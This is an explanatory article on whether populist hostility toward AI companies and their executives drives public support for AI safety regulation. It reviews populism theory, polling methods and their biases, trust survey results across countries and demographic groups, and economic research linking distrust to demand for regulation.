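# Populist anger at AI companies and public support for AI safety regulation

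## What is populist anger at AI companies, and how is public opinion on it measured?

Populist anger at AI companies is hostility toward the firms that build artificial intelligence, and toward the people who own and run them, based on the belief that they enrich themselves at everyone else's expense. These firms include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose chief executives are among the best-known targets. While this hostility has spread, pollsters have kept finding more support than opposition for regulating AI. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports this finding from surveys in the United States, Britain and elsewhere.

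Populist anger at AI companies may explain public support for AI safety regulation, but a person can have either without the other. Someone angry about layoffs, for example, has no obvious reason to think of the rather technical rules that matter most to people who fear an AI catastrophe, such as mandatory testing of a new system before release.

### Populism and AI populism

Most research on populist attitudes starts from Cas Mudde's definition in *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004). Mudde called populism an ideology that sees society as "two homogeneous and antagonistic groups, 'the pure people' versus 'the corrupt elite'", and holds that politics should express the general will of the people. This division is moral. Researchers at the University of Oslo contrast it with socialism's division by economic position, since populists see the elite as corrupt as well as at the top.

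Mudde called the ideology "thin-centred" because it contains few ideas of its own and combines easily with socialism, nationalism or environmentalism. He also described it as "moralistic rather than programmatic". It is therefore easier to predict whom populist voters oppose than which laws they would pass. Populism is also compatible with government by experts. Mudde's example is Canada's Social Credit movement, whose followers wanted the people to set the broad aims and experts to work out how to achieve them. Similarly, a voter could despise AI executives and still be happy for government engineers to test their products.

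Dislike of elites is only one part of populism. Wuttke, Schimpf and Schoen (2020), in *When the Whole Is Greater than the Sum of Its Parts*, argued that the parts must occur together in the same person, so researchers should not average them. Suppose a respondent scores 7 out of 7 for hostility to elites, 7 for seeing politics as good people against bad, and 1 for wanting the people to rule. The average is 5, which looks fairly populist, but by this definition the respondent is not a populist and might prefer rule by a better elite. Wuttke and colleagues checked five populism scales on data from 12 countries and found that the choice of scoring method sometimes overturned earlier results. A poll in which most people distrust AI executives is therefore evidence of populism only if other questions show that the same people hold the other populist attitudes.

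The journalist Jasmine Sun applied the word "populism" to AI in April 2026, days after attacks on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), she defined AI populism as a worldview in which AI is "an elite political project to be resisted". In this view, billionaires make AI and push it on a public that did not ask for it, so they can lay people off and monitor them. According to Sun, AI populists hardly care whether ChatGPT is useful to them and object instead to the change in society that it represents.

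Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites, objected a month later. He doubts that most people are forming a worldview about AI. He thinks they already consider the economy unfair and see AI as more of the same. In his view, AI has become "the avatar of the ills of unrestrained capitalism", and AI populism is ordinary populism. *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, from the newsletter Precariat Musings, quotes both writers and mostly agrees with Merchant. It blames the backlash on elites in English-speaking countries, who it says have kept the gains of economic change for themselves for nearly half a century. Its main evidence is that people in China, where living standards have risen fast since 1979, are more positive about AI.

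That comparison is suggestive, but China and the United States differ in too many ways for it to settle much. The two positions are also closer than they look. Sun described a worldview that can affect politics without most citizens holding it, and Sun too traced the mood to an anti-elite feeling older than the current AI boom. In practice, the positions differ on what would calm people down. Rules on AI might do so if the anger is about AI, but even the most careful testing law would not reduce the anger if AI is only the latest example of an unfair economy.

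### What people dislike, and what they want done

Poll questions often fail to distinguish between attitudes toward AI technology, AI companies, their owners, and elites in general. A graphic designer may hate image generators but have no view of the firms that make them, while an office worker may use a chatbot every day and think its maker reckless. Some people object to a particular billionaire, and others would distrust whoever was in charge. According to Sun, many people also group AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic together under "Big Tech".

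Some much-quoted poll results don't separate anger at AI companies from other attitudes. Dreksler and colleagues note that in July 2023, 82% of US voters agreed that tech company executives can't be trusted to regulate the AI industry themselves. A respondent could agree because they dislike the executives, doubt that any industry can regulate itself, or think AI is too dangerous to leave to anybody. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) took a better approach, using a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults that measured trust in AI technology, trust in AI companies, trust in government and perceived risk separately, so that it could compare each with support for slowing AI down.

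Pollsters seldom ask about anger itself. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) examines a database of public opinion surveys on AI from 2014 to 2023 and finds that 88% of the questions concerned what people know or judge, while only 4% concerned what they feel. Much of the evidence for "anger" actually shows distrust or worry, which are milder and may have different consequences.

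The word "regulation" needs the same care. AI safety regulation, in the narrow sense, consists of binding rules meant to reduce catastrophic AI risk: the risk that AI causes mass harm, for example by helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction or by escaping human control. Mandatory testing, a duty to be able to shut a system down, a duty to report serious incidents, and a pause on stronger systems all belong here. A good deal of what people ask for under the heading of AI does not:

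- A local ban on data centers protects a town's electricity, water and quiet. It may slow the industry a little, but Sun's acquaintances in AI complain that the builders simply go to another country.
- A tax on AI firms changes who gets the money and leaves the systems as they were.
- Child safety rules govern what a chatbot may say to a minor.
- Antitrust action breaks up or restrains large firms. Several smaller firms could build the same dangerous system, perhaps in more of a hurry.

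Any of these four policies may be good policy, but a voter who backs all of them has not yet expressed a view on catastrophe, and a pollster would be wrong to count that voter as a supporter of "AI safety". Some proposals are borderline, such as a nationwide halt to data center construction whose sponsors want to slow the most powerful systems. In those cases, the purpose and likely effect matter more than the name.

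### Four ways the anger could affect support for safety rules

The simplest possibility is that anger at AI companies makes people want more control over them. People who think a company will cut corners for profit have a reason to want it inspected, and they may not care much which danger the inspectors are looking for. If so, people who distrust AI companies should favor mandatory testing more than otherwise similar people who trust them, and a message that increases distrust should increase support for testing. One obstacle is that the inspectors would work for the government, and in a British survey of May 2023 cited by Dreksler and colleagues in the Brookings article, 68% of adults had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

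Anger at AI companies may also discredit warnings about AI. The heads of these companies have talked publicly about AI escaping control and about the end of human work, and people who think they are liars may dismiss the danger as a sales pitch. Sun reports that AI's opponents see Altman as two-faced and think little better of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for worrying about workers while profiting from their replacement. But a widely shared video by Senator Bernie Sanders, made up largely of clips of AI executives talking, presents their statements as admissions. An experiment can test whether the public hears admissions or sales pitches by giving people the same warning from different speakers.

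Anger may also divert demand from safety regulation to other remedies. Populism comes with no program, so anyone who has one ready can attach it to the anger. Sun calls "because AI" the new "because China", a reason people give for whatever policy they already wanted, and cites single-payer health care and a billionaire tax as examples. *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, for example, mentions the industry's talk of destroying civilization but proposes no safety rules, only shorter working weeks, windfall taxes, data dividends and part-public ownership. Diversion would be hard to detect in a poll that asked about one policy at a time, since an angry respondent can say yes to everything. It would appear when people had to rank the remedies, or when legislators ran short of time.

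Finally, the anger could make the issue partisan. Mudde observed that the people populists appeal to generally wait for a leader to mobilize them. Such a leader belongs to a party, and the leader's support may lead the other party's voters to oppose the cause. Political scientists call this kind of signal an elite cue. In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues still listed as an open question which party cues would shape opinion on AI. One sign of partisanship would be a gap in opinion between the parties that widens after a prominent politician takes up the subject.

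All of these could be true at once, for different people or even for the same person. An overall figure for support would then hide substantial opposing effects.

### How the survey methods work

In a **forced choice**, respondents must pick between two competing positions, for instance "the government should require safety tests even if that slows AI down" and "the government should avoid rules that slow AI down". This makes people face a trade-off that a plain "do you support safety tests?" lets them ignore. The drawback is that the pollster chooses the alternatives. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked adults about AI in 2023, 28% saw more risks than benefits, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and the largest group, 43%, thought the two were equal. Dreksler and colleagues use this result to show how much a selective summary can leave out. A forced choice without a middle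 option would also have hidden the 43%, by making them pick a side.

A **conjoint experiment** has people compare whole proposals whose features vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and Britain. Each respondent compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. A proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either governments or firms in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. Because these features were combined at random, the researchers could measure support for each one by how often people chose proposals that included it. People chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gaps on the other two features were about a quarter as large.

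Those percentages describe proposals, so they do not mean that 56% of people prefer safety. A minority with strong views can move the average a long way. Respondents also react only to the features the researchers included and the words used to describe them. "Safety" in this experiment referred to AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, so the result is weak evidence about public support for rules to prevent catastrophe.

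Results can also change with the method. In July 2023, a pollster gave US voters arguments for national and for international regulation of AI, and the voters preferred international regulation by 41% to 24%. Lundgren and Tallberg's American respondents showed no clear preference between the two. Opinion may have changed in the two and a half years between the studies, but the arguments may well have influenced the answers in 2023.

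Campaigners often use **MaxDiff**, short for "maximum difference", to choose their messages. Respondents see several small sets of messages, perhaps four at a time, and mark the most and least compelling in each. If a message appears 100 times and respondents pick it as best 40 times and worst 25 times, it scores 40 minus 25, or +15. A message they picked as best 15 times and never as worst would also score +15, although it divides respondents much less. Each set has one "best" and one "worst", so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores average zero. Some message will come top even if respondents find none of them compelling, and adding weak messages will raise the scores of the others.

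In a **dial test**, people turn a dial or move a slider to rate a speech or advertisement as it plays, and the researcher plots the average rating as a moving line, often one for each party. Dial tests are good at finding the phrases that raise or lower an audience's ratings. But the speaker's voice, the music and the applause also affect the ratings, and by the end people may have forgotten what they liked earlier.

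Neither MaxDiff nor a dial test measures persuasion. People can find a message about greedy billionaires very compelling because they already agreed with it. To learn whether a message changes minds, a researcher has to show it to a randomly chosen group, show another group nothing or something unrelated, and then ask both the same policy question. Even if the message really changes the answers, the researcher learns little about salience, meaning how important people think AI is compared with the cost of rent.

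### Why support can look larger than it is

Most online polls use opt-in panels, which anyone with internet access can volunteer to join, usually for small rewards. The alternative is a probability sample, in which pollsters select respondents at random. The nonprofit Pew Research Center draws households at random from national address lists and contacts them by mail, which makes it hard for one person to answer the same survey many times. Probability sampling is slow and expensive. In the database that Dreksler and colleagues examined, only 18% of the AI surveys whose recruitment method they could classify had used it.

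Opt-in panels attract people who rush through the questions for the money, and lately some use AI programs to do it. In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020), Pew used more than 60,000 interviews to compare six online sources and found that such bogus respondents made up about 4% to 7% of the opt-in samples. They tended to choose the positive option rather than answer at random.

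Bogus respondents who always say yes have a modest effect on polls about popular policies. If 60% of genuine respondents favor a rule and 5% of the sample is bogus, the poll reports 62%. The distortion is severe for a rare opinion, where a true 3% becomes about 8%. Errors are especially large for young adults and Hispanic adults, because bogus respondents often claim to belong to one of these groups. Pew Research Center found that in one opt-in survey, 12% of those who gave their age as under 30 said they had a license to operate a nuclear submarine, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic. In a December 2023 opt-in poll, one in five young Americans called the Holocaust a myth, a result that Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) judged almost certainly wrong. WPXI, a television station, reported that the figure was 3% when Pew put the question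 to its own panel. Sun and others describe young people as the angriest about AI, so startling numbers on young people's extreme views are worth checking. The bias can also understate hostility. If the question is "do you trust AI companies?", careless yeses make the companies look more trusted than they are.

The margin of error printed under a poll does not account for any of this. For a perfectly random sample of 1,000, the margin is about 3 points either way, and for a subgroup of 150 it is about 8. The American Association for Public Opinion Research calls such a margin misleading for opt-in samples, as the pollster Gary Langer (2026) reminded one of its conferences in May.

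Sponsorship can also bias polls. Groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation pay for them, and each has an interest in the results. In medicine, where researchers have studied this problem longest, industry funding is associated with conclusions that favor the industry and with negative results going unpublished. A sponsor can skew an AI poll without falsifying anything, for example by putting three questions about billionaires before the one about regulation, describing only a bill's benefits, or commissioning ten questions and publishing six. In a MaxDiff test, the sponsor usually writes the messages, including the weak ones that compete with its preferred message. The full questionnaire, in its original order, is therefore a better guide to a poll than the press release.

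The form of a question also affects the answers, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, a habit called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* examines statements such as the claim that global elites were behind the attacks of September 11, 2001. An agree/disagree question would probably overstate how many people believe a similar statement about AI, such as "AI is a scheme by billionaires to control ordinary people."

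Reversing a statement is a check on acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of content, because the bias then lowers measured support for regulation instead of raising it. Support for AI regulation in general holds up under this check. In an international survey in October 2022, 71% of respondents disagreed that AI regulation is *not* needed.

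## How hostile is the public to AI companies and their owners?

Most Americans distrust AI companies, and about as many did in 2024. The best measurement is a Pew Research Center survey that asked a random sample of 5,119 US adults in February 2026 how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% answered "not too much" or "none", while 8% had "quite a bit" or "a great deal". Pew also found 59% when it asked the same question in August 2024. The share with no confidence at all, probably the closest of these answers to hostility, went from 20% to 21%.

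Other pollsters have repeated questions too. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a yearly series with Bentley University, covers trust in "businesses" that use AI, which could include a bank with a chatbot as well as OpenAI. In *The AI Trust Report*, Laughlin (2026) tracked ten AI brands for the polling firm Morning Consult and averaged their net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. For *The AI Paradox* (2026), made with the Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures, Gallup asked more than 1,500 members of Gen Z, aged 14 to 29, whether AI makes them angry.

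| Source | Question | Who answered | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI | US adults | 37% (2021), 52% (2023) | 52% (2026) |
| Gallup | Trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly | US adults | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| Gallup | The same question | Aged 18–29 | 30% (2025) | 20% (2026) |
| Laughlin | Average net trust in ten AI brands | US adults | +12 (October 2025) | +8.5 (April 2026) |
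| Gallup | AI makes me angry | Aged 14–29 | 22% (2025) | 31% (2026) |

Concern about AI among adults overall jumped in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed level since. Trust in businesses fell slightly in 2026 but was still higher than in 2023 or 2024. Only young people have turned sharply against AI and AI companies in the past year. So if support for regulation has grown among adults overall since 2024, rising distrust of the companies is unlikely to be the main reason.

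The positive scores for AI brands seem inconsistent with Pew's 59%. Morning Consult asks whether people trust a named brand, such as Gemini or Microsoft Copilot, "to do the right thing", and on average 58% have no opinion. When it asked 1,048 adults in May 2026 whether "AI companies" could be trusted to use AI responsibly, the net score was -14. People evidently view a product they know more favorably than the industry that makes it. Laughlin also ranks AI tenth in distrust among 198 brand categories, but the scores near the top are close together, and the categories next to AI are hard seltzer and social media.

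Press accounts sometimes treat opinion of AI as opinion of the AI industry. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) calls the industry less popular than Donald Trump or ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The comparison probably comes from an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early March, in which 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one (Fortune, 2026). The question was about AI rather than AI companies, so a voter could have answered negatively while thinking of fake videos or homework.

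The public dislikes some AI companies more than others. Axios (2026) published a ranking of the reputations of America's 100 most visible companies, in which Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th. The Harris Poll (2026) surveyed 18,523 Americans for the ranking, first asking them which companies they were familiar with. About three-quarters of Americans have no opinion of Anthropic in Morning Consult's data, so its high rank probably reflects the views of a well-informed minority.

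British opinion of AI companies is clearly negative. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, published in June 2026 and based on a YouGov survey from December 2025, puts net favorability at -24 for AI companies and -33 for US AI companies, compared with +26 for independent regulators. Diffusion advises campaigners who want stricter rules, so its interpretations need some caution. But the nine-point lower score for US companies suggests that part of what Britons dislike is dependence on a foreign country, which an American poll wouldn't show.

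### Altman, Musk and the other executives

Polls show the most hostility toward individual executives. In August 2026, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked just over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 81% distrusted Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, and 79% distrusted Peter Thiel, who co-founded it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was distrusted by 71%, Elon Musk by 70% and Sam Altman by 69%. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted of the nine executives in the poll, but only 35% trusted him.

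The word "hate" comes from the headline, but the question was about trust. The answer options also raised the distrust figures. TechSpot reports that 31% of respondents trusted Altman, 30% trusted Musk and 29% trusted Zuckerberg. Each of these adds up to exactly 100% with the matching distrust figure, so respondents apparently could not answer "don't know". A 22-year-old who had never heard of Alex Karp would have had to choose between trusting and distrusting him, and few people would trust a stranger with AI.

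Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports an April 2026 poll that asked 2,000 US adults of all ages for their opinion of Altman and let them say they had none. It found that 31% were not familiar with him, 24% felt neutral, 28% had an unfavorable opinion and 18% had a favorable one. Altman is therefore unpopular by about three to two among people who have a view, but more than half of American adults have no view either way, even though many journalists treat him as the face of the industry. Young adults may well know him better and like him less, so the two polls don't contradict each other.

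Morning Consult's respondents were similarly lukewarm about AI leaders in general. Only 12% agreed that the leaders of US AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy, but only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement. Just 23% agreed that the companies are forcing their products on consumers. This criticism is close to the core of AI populism as Jasmine Sun defined it, but it was among the least popular of the 16 in the survey.

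### Who is angriest

Gallup's Gen Z survey comes closest to measuring anger, although its question was about AI, not the companies. In the survey, 31% said AI makes them angry, compared with 42% who felt anxious and 49% who felt curious, the most common feeling. Among young people who never use AI, 59% were angry, compared with 18% of daily users. Using AI may make people less angry, or angry people may avoid using it, and a single survey can't show which. Anger among daily users barely changed over the year, so most of the overall increase in anger must have come from people who use AI less often or not at all.

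However, daily users' excitement about AI fell by 18 points in a year, and their hopefulness fell by 11. In Britain, Diffusion sorted the public into six groups by attitude. In one group, the "Pragmatic Sceptics", 82% have used AI tools and 81% are concerned about AI's future. They make up 16% of adults and are mostly well educated. The "Market Optimists", a group of the same size, use AI just as much, but only 27% are concerned. Diffusion used concern to form the groups, so this difference is partly a result of its method. Still, the Pragmatic Sceptics cast doubt on the industry's hope that people will view AI more favourably once they have tried it.

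**Age** differences vary by question and country. Young Americans trust AI brands the least, with a net score of +4 compared with +18 for millennials. They are also the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of adults under 30 expect it to be negative, compared with 35% of those 65 and over. General concern among young Americans, however, has only risen nearly to the level among older ones. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) gives Pew's June figures as 55% for adults under 30 and 59% for those 65 and over. In Britain, older people are clearly more worried, with concern at 78% among those 55 and over and 63% among those aged 18 to 24.

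**Income** divides Americans most clearly. Adults earning at least $100,000 give AI companies a net score of +11 for using AI responsibly, while those earning under $50,000 give them -22. In Pew's February survey, 34% of people in upper-income families expected AI to affect them personally for the better and 24% for the worse. In lower-income families, the figures were 17% and 32%.

Women are more hostile to AI than men are in both the United States and Britain. American women are about twice as likely to expect personal harm from AI as personal benefit, while American men are evenly split. In Britain, 13% of women are excited about AI, compared with 25% of men. The gap may have more to do with these societies than with AI, because men and women trust ChatGPT almost equally on average across the 28 countries where Morning Consult measures trust in it. Ethnic minorities are often more favorable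 toward AI than the white majority. Asian Americans are the only large racial group in Pew's survey who expect more personal benefit than harm.

### Where the hostility comes from

Ignorance of the technology explains little of the public's hostility to AI companies, since AI experts are far more optimistic about AI but have almost as little confidence in the companies. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) found a wide gap in what the two groups expected from AI. According to a news summary, *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 56% of experts expected AI to benefit the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Yet 55% of experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in the companies. eWeek quotes one expert who doubted that responsibility counts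 for much when companies decide what to build and how fast to release it. Pew Research Center notes that experts at universities were much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence in the companies.

Some of the distrust is older than the AI boom. In a poll by Axios and the Illinois Institute of Technology in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, three-quarters of respondents thought tech companies were too big, including 83% of conservatives. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants a crackdown on AI, includes the poll in its collection *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). Social media is the obvious source of this distrust. According to Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, about six in ten teenagers doubt that big tech companies will put their well-being before profit, and nearly half doubt the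 companies' ability to make responsible decisions about AI. Adults gave social media platforms a lower score (-23) than AI companies (-14) for using AI responsibly. These figures fit the idea that AI companies inherited a bad reputation, particularly as Meta and Google belong to both industries.

Resentment of wealth is easiest to see in Britain, where 68% expect AI mainly to benefit "the wealthiest households and corporations", while 10% expect it to benefit the working or middle class. In a focus group discussion about who would gain, a participant named Mira said, "Not us. Just the billionaires." But Britons may say much the same about most economic changes. In the same survey, 62% thought success depends more on being given opportunities than on hard work. Among the criticisms Morning Consult presented to Americans, putting profit before the public good (31%) ranked below spreading misinformation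 (39%) and threatening jobs (38%).

**Surveillance** could explain why Karp and Thiel did worse than Altman, whose company is far better known. Palantir sells software that armies, police forces and immigration authorities use to combine and search data. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% of Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure. Morning Consult asked about AI's effects in 11 areas, and privacy scored worst. Concern about surveillance may also help explain Anthropic's good reputation, since the company publicly refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance. Neither case is strong evidence, because many respondents probably knew little about Karp, and Anthropic differs from OpenAI in other ways.

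The New Republic blames much of the hostility on what AI executives have said. It argues that for years Altman and Amodei have alternated between talk of AI exterminating humanity and talk of it taking everyone's job, while ordinary people worried about rent and gasoline prices. The public seems to have listened. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (May 2026), nearly six in ten people in the UK agreed with Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. It is harder to establish whether people also feel despised, but the closest figure is the 33% of Americans who agreed that AI companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns.

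**General distrust of institutions** also accounts for much of the low trust in AI companies. In Morning Consult's May survey, AI companies did better than large tech companies, news organizations and the federal government, which came last at -28. Americans have even less confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively (67% have little or none) than in companies to develop it responsibly. When told on an 80,000 Hours podcast that the public trusts neither, Eileen Yam of Pew asked, "Who's supposed to do it then?" Young people are especially disillusioned. In Harvard's youth survey, only 13% of Americans aged 18 to 29 think the country is headed in the right direction (Selker, *New poll*, 2026). In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), more people aged 18 to 34 chose "neither" than chose either party when asked whom they trusted to bring down the cost of living.

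General distrust can't explain all of the hostility, because young people's trust in businesses that use AI fell by a third in a single year. Gallup found that over the same year, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. Fortune (2026) argues that Gen Z workers are less afraid of the technology than angry at being left unprotected from it. It cites a survey in which 44% of Gen Z workers admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI plans, compared with 29% of all workers. Those rates seem suspiciously high for admitted sabotage, but the timing of the fall in trust suggests that worry about work is involved.

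### Countries where people like AI

ChatGPT is much the same product in Lagos as in London, so if AI itself caused the hostility, people in both cities should feel it. They do not. Laughlin compares net trust in ChatGPT across 28 countries:

| Country | Net trust in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | +80 |
| India | +73 |
| Brazil | +56 |
| South Korea | +47 |
| Germany | +22 |
| Japan | +21 |
| United States | +18 |
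| United Kingdom | +11 |
| Sweden | +11 |
| Netherlands | +10 |
| Canada | +3 |

Laughlin concludes that distrust is concentrated in the English-speaking rich countries. But Swedes and the Dutch trust ChatGPT slightly less than Britons do, and trust is not much higher in most other rich countries in the data than in the United States. It might be more accurate to say that trust is low in rich countries with slow growth, except South Korea. That would fit the argument in Precariat Musings that people welcome AI when their living standards have been rising. The newsletter's example is China, which is missing from the data because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there.

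Some of the gap may come from the surveys. Online polls in India and Nigeria tend to reach people who are younger, more urban and better off than the population as a whole, and in the United States well-off people are more likely to trust AI companies. People in some countries also give more positive answers about almost anything, and people can trust a chatbot without trusting the company that owns it. Still, these problems would have to be very large to produce a 55-point difference between India and the United States.

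The share of Japanese people using ChatGPT grew by more than 15 percentage points in the year to April 2026, and trust in it also grew. In the United States, chatbot use rose too, but trust in AI brands has fallen since October 2025.

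## Do people who distrust AI companies want stricter rules?

People who distrust an industry usually want the government to control it more. For AI, the evidence is mixed. In an American survey from 2023, people who distrusted AI companies were more in favor of slowing AI down. A much larger survey of seven countries in December 2025 found no clear link between distrust of technology firms and support for regulation. Economists have disagreed for years about whether people who distrust companies generally want more regulation, because many of those people also distrust the government. The same problem arises with AI.

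### Why distrustful people might still want regulation

It seems odd for people to want more regulation from a government they consider corrupt. Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010), in *Regulation and Distrust*, built a mathematical model in which this is a sensible choice:

1. Families raise their children to be either civic, meaning considerate toward strangers, or uncivic.
2. As adults, people can start businesses, which earn anything from 0 to 1 unit of income. Routine work earns nothing.
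3. Businesses run by civic people harm nobody. Businesses run by uncivic people harm everyone, for example through pollution or dangerous goods, and the harm is greater than the earnings.
4. People vote on whether new businesses should need official permission.
5. Officials come from the same population as everyone else, and the uncivic ones demand bribes.

An example with invented numbers shows why a distrustful public would vote for permits. Suppose each uncivic business does 2 units of harm and 40% of people are uncivic. Without regulation, everyone starts a business. Earnings average 0.5 units per person, but harm averages 0.8, so people end up 0.3 units worse off than if there were no businesses.

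Now suppose that businesses need permits, that civic officials refuse everyone, and that uncivic officials grant a permit for a bribe of 0.5 units. An applicant has a 40% chance of meeting a corrupt official, and only half of applicants have a business worth the bribe, so 20% of people get a permit. Averaged over the whole population, their businesses earn 0.15 units and do 0.16 units of harm, a net loss of 0.01. Corrupt regulation is much better than none in this case because it keeps most businesses out. If only 10% of people were uncivic, the same permits would cut a gain of 0.3 units per person to about 0.03.

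In the model, regulation also affects trust. Where officials block businesses or demand bribes, families gain little from raising their children to be civic-minded, so distrust persists. A society can settle into either high trust with few rules or low trust with many rules.

The evidence fits the model fairly well. Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries and found that distrust of other people accounted for about a third of the variation in how many steps it takes to open a business. Where the share of people with no confidence at all in major companies was 10 percentage points higher, opening a business took about 16% more steps, after adjusting for income, education and population. Countries whose people distrusted civil servants also had more red tape, which is the puzzle the model is meant to explain. But the correlation disappeared when only poor countries were compared.

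In a separate analysis of individuals around the world, Aghion and colleagues found that distrustful people were more likely to favor government control of the economy, even when they thought the government was corrupt and ineffective. They described this as consistent with distrust causing demand for regulation, but did not prove that it does.

The model fits catastrophic AI risk in one respect, since the harm would fall on everyone, not just a company's customers. But it fits AI badly in another. Corrupt regulation helps in the model because having to pay a bribe deters many businesses from opening, whereas a few very rich AI companies could easily pay. A careless inspector who approved one dangerous system might also prevent no harm at all. Someone who thinks the government is incompetent therefore has a better reason to doubt AI testing than to doubt ordinary business permits.

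### When people trust the government even less

In *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?* (2014; final version in *Public Choice*, 2015), Pitlik and Kouba objected that people who distrust strangers tend to distrust officials as well as companies. They argued that support for government intervention depends on which of the two a person distrusts more.

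Pitlik and Kouba used surveys of more than 100,000 people in 37 developed countries between 1990 and 2008. They scored each person's support for government intervention from 0 to 1, based on questions about state ownership of business, the government's responsibility to provide for people, and whether competition is harmful. Trust in other people did not predict the score by itself, but trust in the state compared with trust in companies did. The score was about 0.14 higher for someone with full confidence in the state and none in companies than for someone with the opposite views. They concluded that distrust of other people leads to support for intervention only among those who have less confidence in companies than in the state.

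They applied this to the 2008 financial crisis, arguing that lost trust in companies would increase demand for regulation only if trust in the state had not fallen even further. If the same reasoning applies to AI, distrust of companies might not increase demand for regulation in the United States, where Morning Consult's respondents trusted the federal government even less than AI companies.

However, Pitlik and Kouba's detailed estimates are more encouraging for supporters of regulation than their conclusion is. When they entered the two kinds of trust separately, full confidence in companies lowered the intervention score by 0.093 compared with no confidence. Full confidence in the state raised it by only 0.022, an effect too small to distinguish reliably from zero. On these figures, someone who lost the same amount of confidence in both would still want more intervention. In a later article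 in *Public Choice*, Pál Czeglédi also argued that the two kinds of trust have unequal effects. He suggested that people have a biased view of what government intervention costs society, so they do not simply weigh bad companies against bad government.

Distrust may also make people's views more extreme without moving them all in the same direction. *Radical Distrust* (Pitlik and Rode, 2019) used data on up to 190,000 people in 68 democracies and found that those who trust others hold more moderate views on government intervention and redistribution. If AI is similar, some distrustful people may want to ban it while others want no rules at all, and average support for regulation would not reveal the split.

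### Distrust and support for slowing or banning AI

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* tested whether distrust predicts support for restrictions on AI. The data came from an online survey of US adults in May to July 2023 by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit interested in the moral status of AI. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about two kinds of policy on a scale from 1 to 7:

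- **Slowing AI down.** One statement supported public campaigns to slow AI development, and another supported "government regulation that slows down AI development". A third opposed such regulation, and the researchers reversed its score.
- **Banning some AI.** The statements supported bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centers large enough to train it, and on the development of sentience in AI.

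Average support was 4.8 for slowing AI and 4.7 for the bans, somewhat above the neutral answer of 4.

The researchers measured trust in AI companies by asking how much people trusted the companies, whether the creators of large language models, such as OpenAI, "put safety over profits", and whether the creators of an AI can control all current and future versions of it. They measured trust in government by combining a question about trusting governments with two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI.

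The table shows how each factor predicted support when the researchers held the others constant, along with age, gender, income, education, race, politics and exposure to AI. The numbers are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. One standard deviation of support is about 1.6 points on the seven-point scale.

| Factor | Slowing AI | Slowing AI, with perceived risk held constant | Banning some AI | Banning some AI, with perceived risk held constant |
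|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | +0.49 | – | +0.59 |

People who distrusted AI companies were more supportive of slowing AI down. Support was about 0.4 points higher (out of 7) for each standard deviation decrease in trust. The link between distrust and support for bans was less than half as strong, and it disappeared when the researchers controlled for perceived risk, which they measured by asking whether AI is likely to cause human extinction and whether it may harm the respondent, other Americans and future generations. Fear of AI predicted support for both policies far better than distrust of the companies did.

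Support for a ban on AI smarter than humans is much closer to support for AI safety regulation than a general wish for slower progress is. When the researchers replaced their measure of trust in government with the single question about trusting governments, trust in companies did not predict support for bans, even before they added perceived risk to the analysis.

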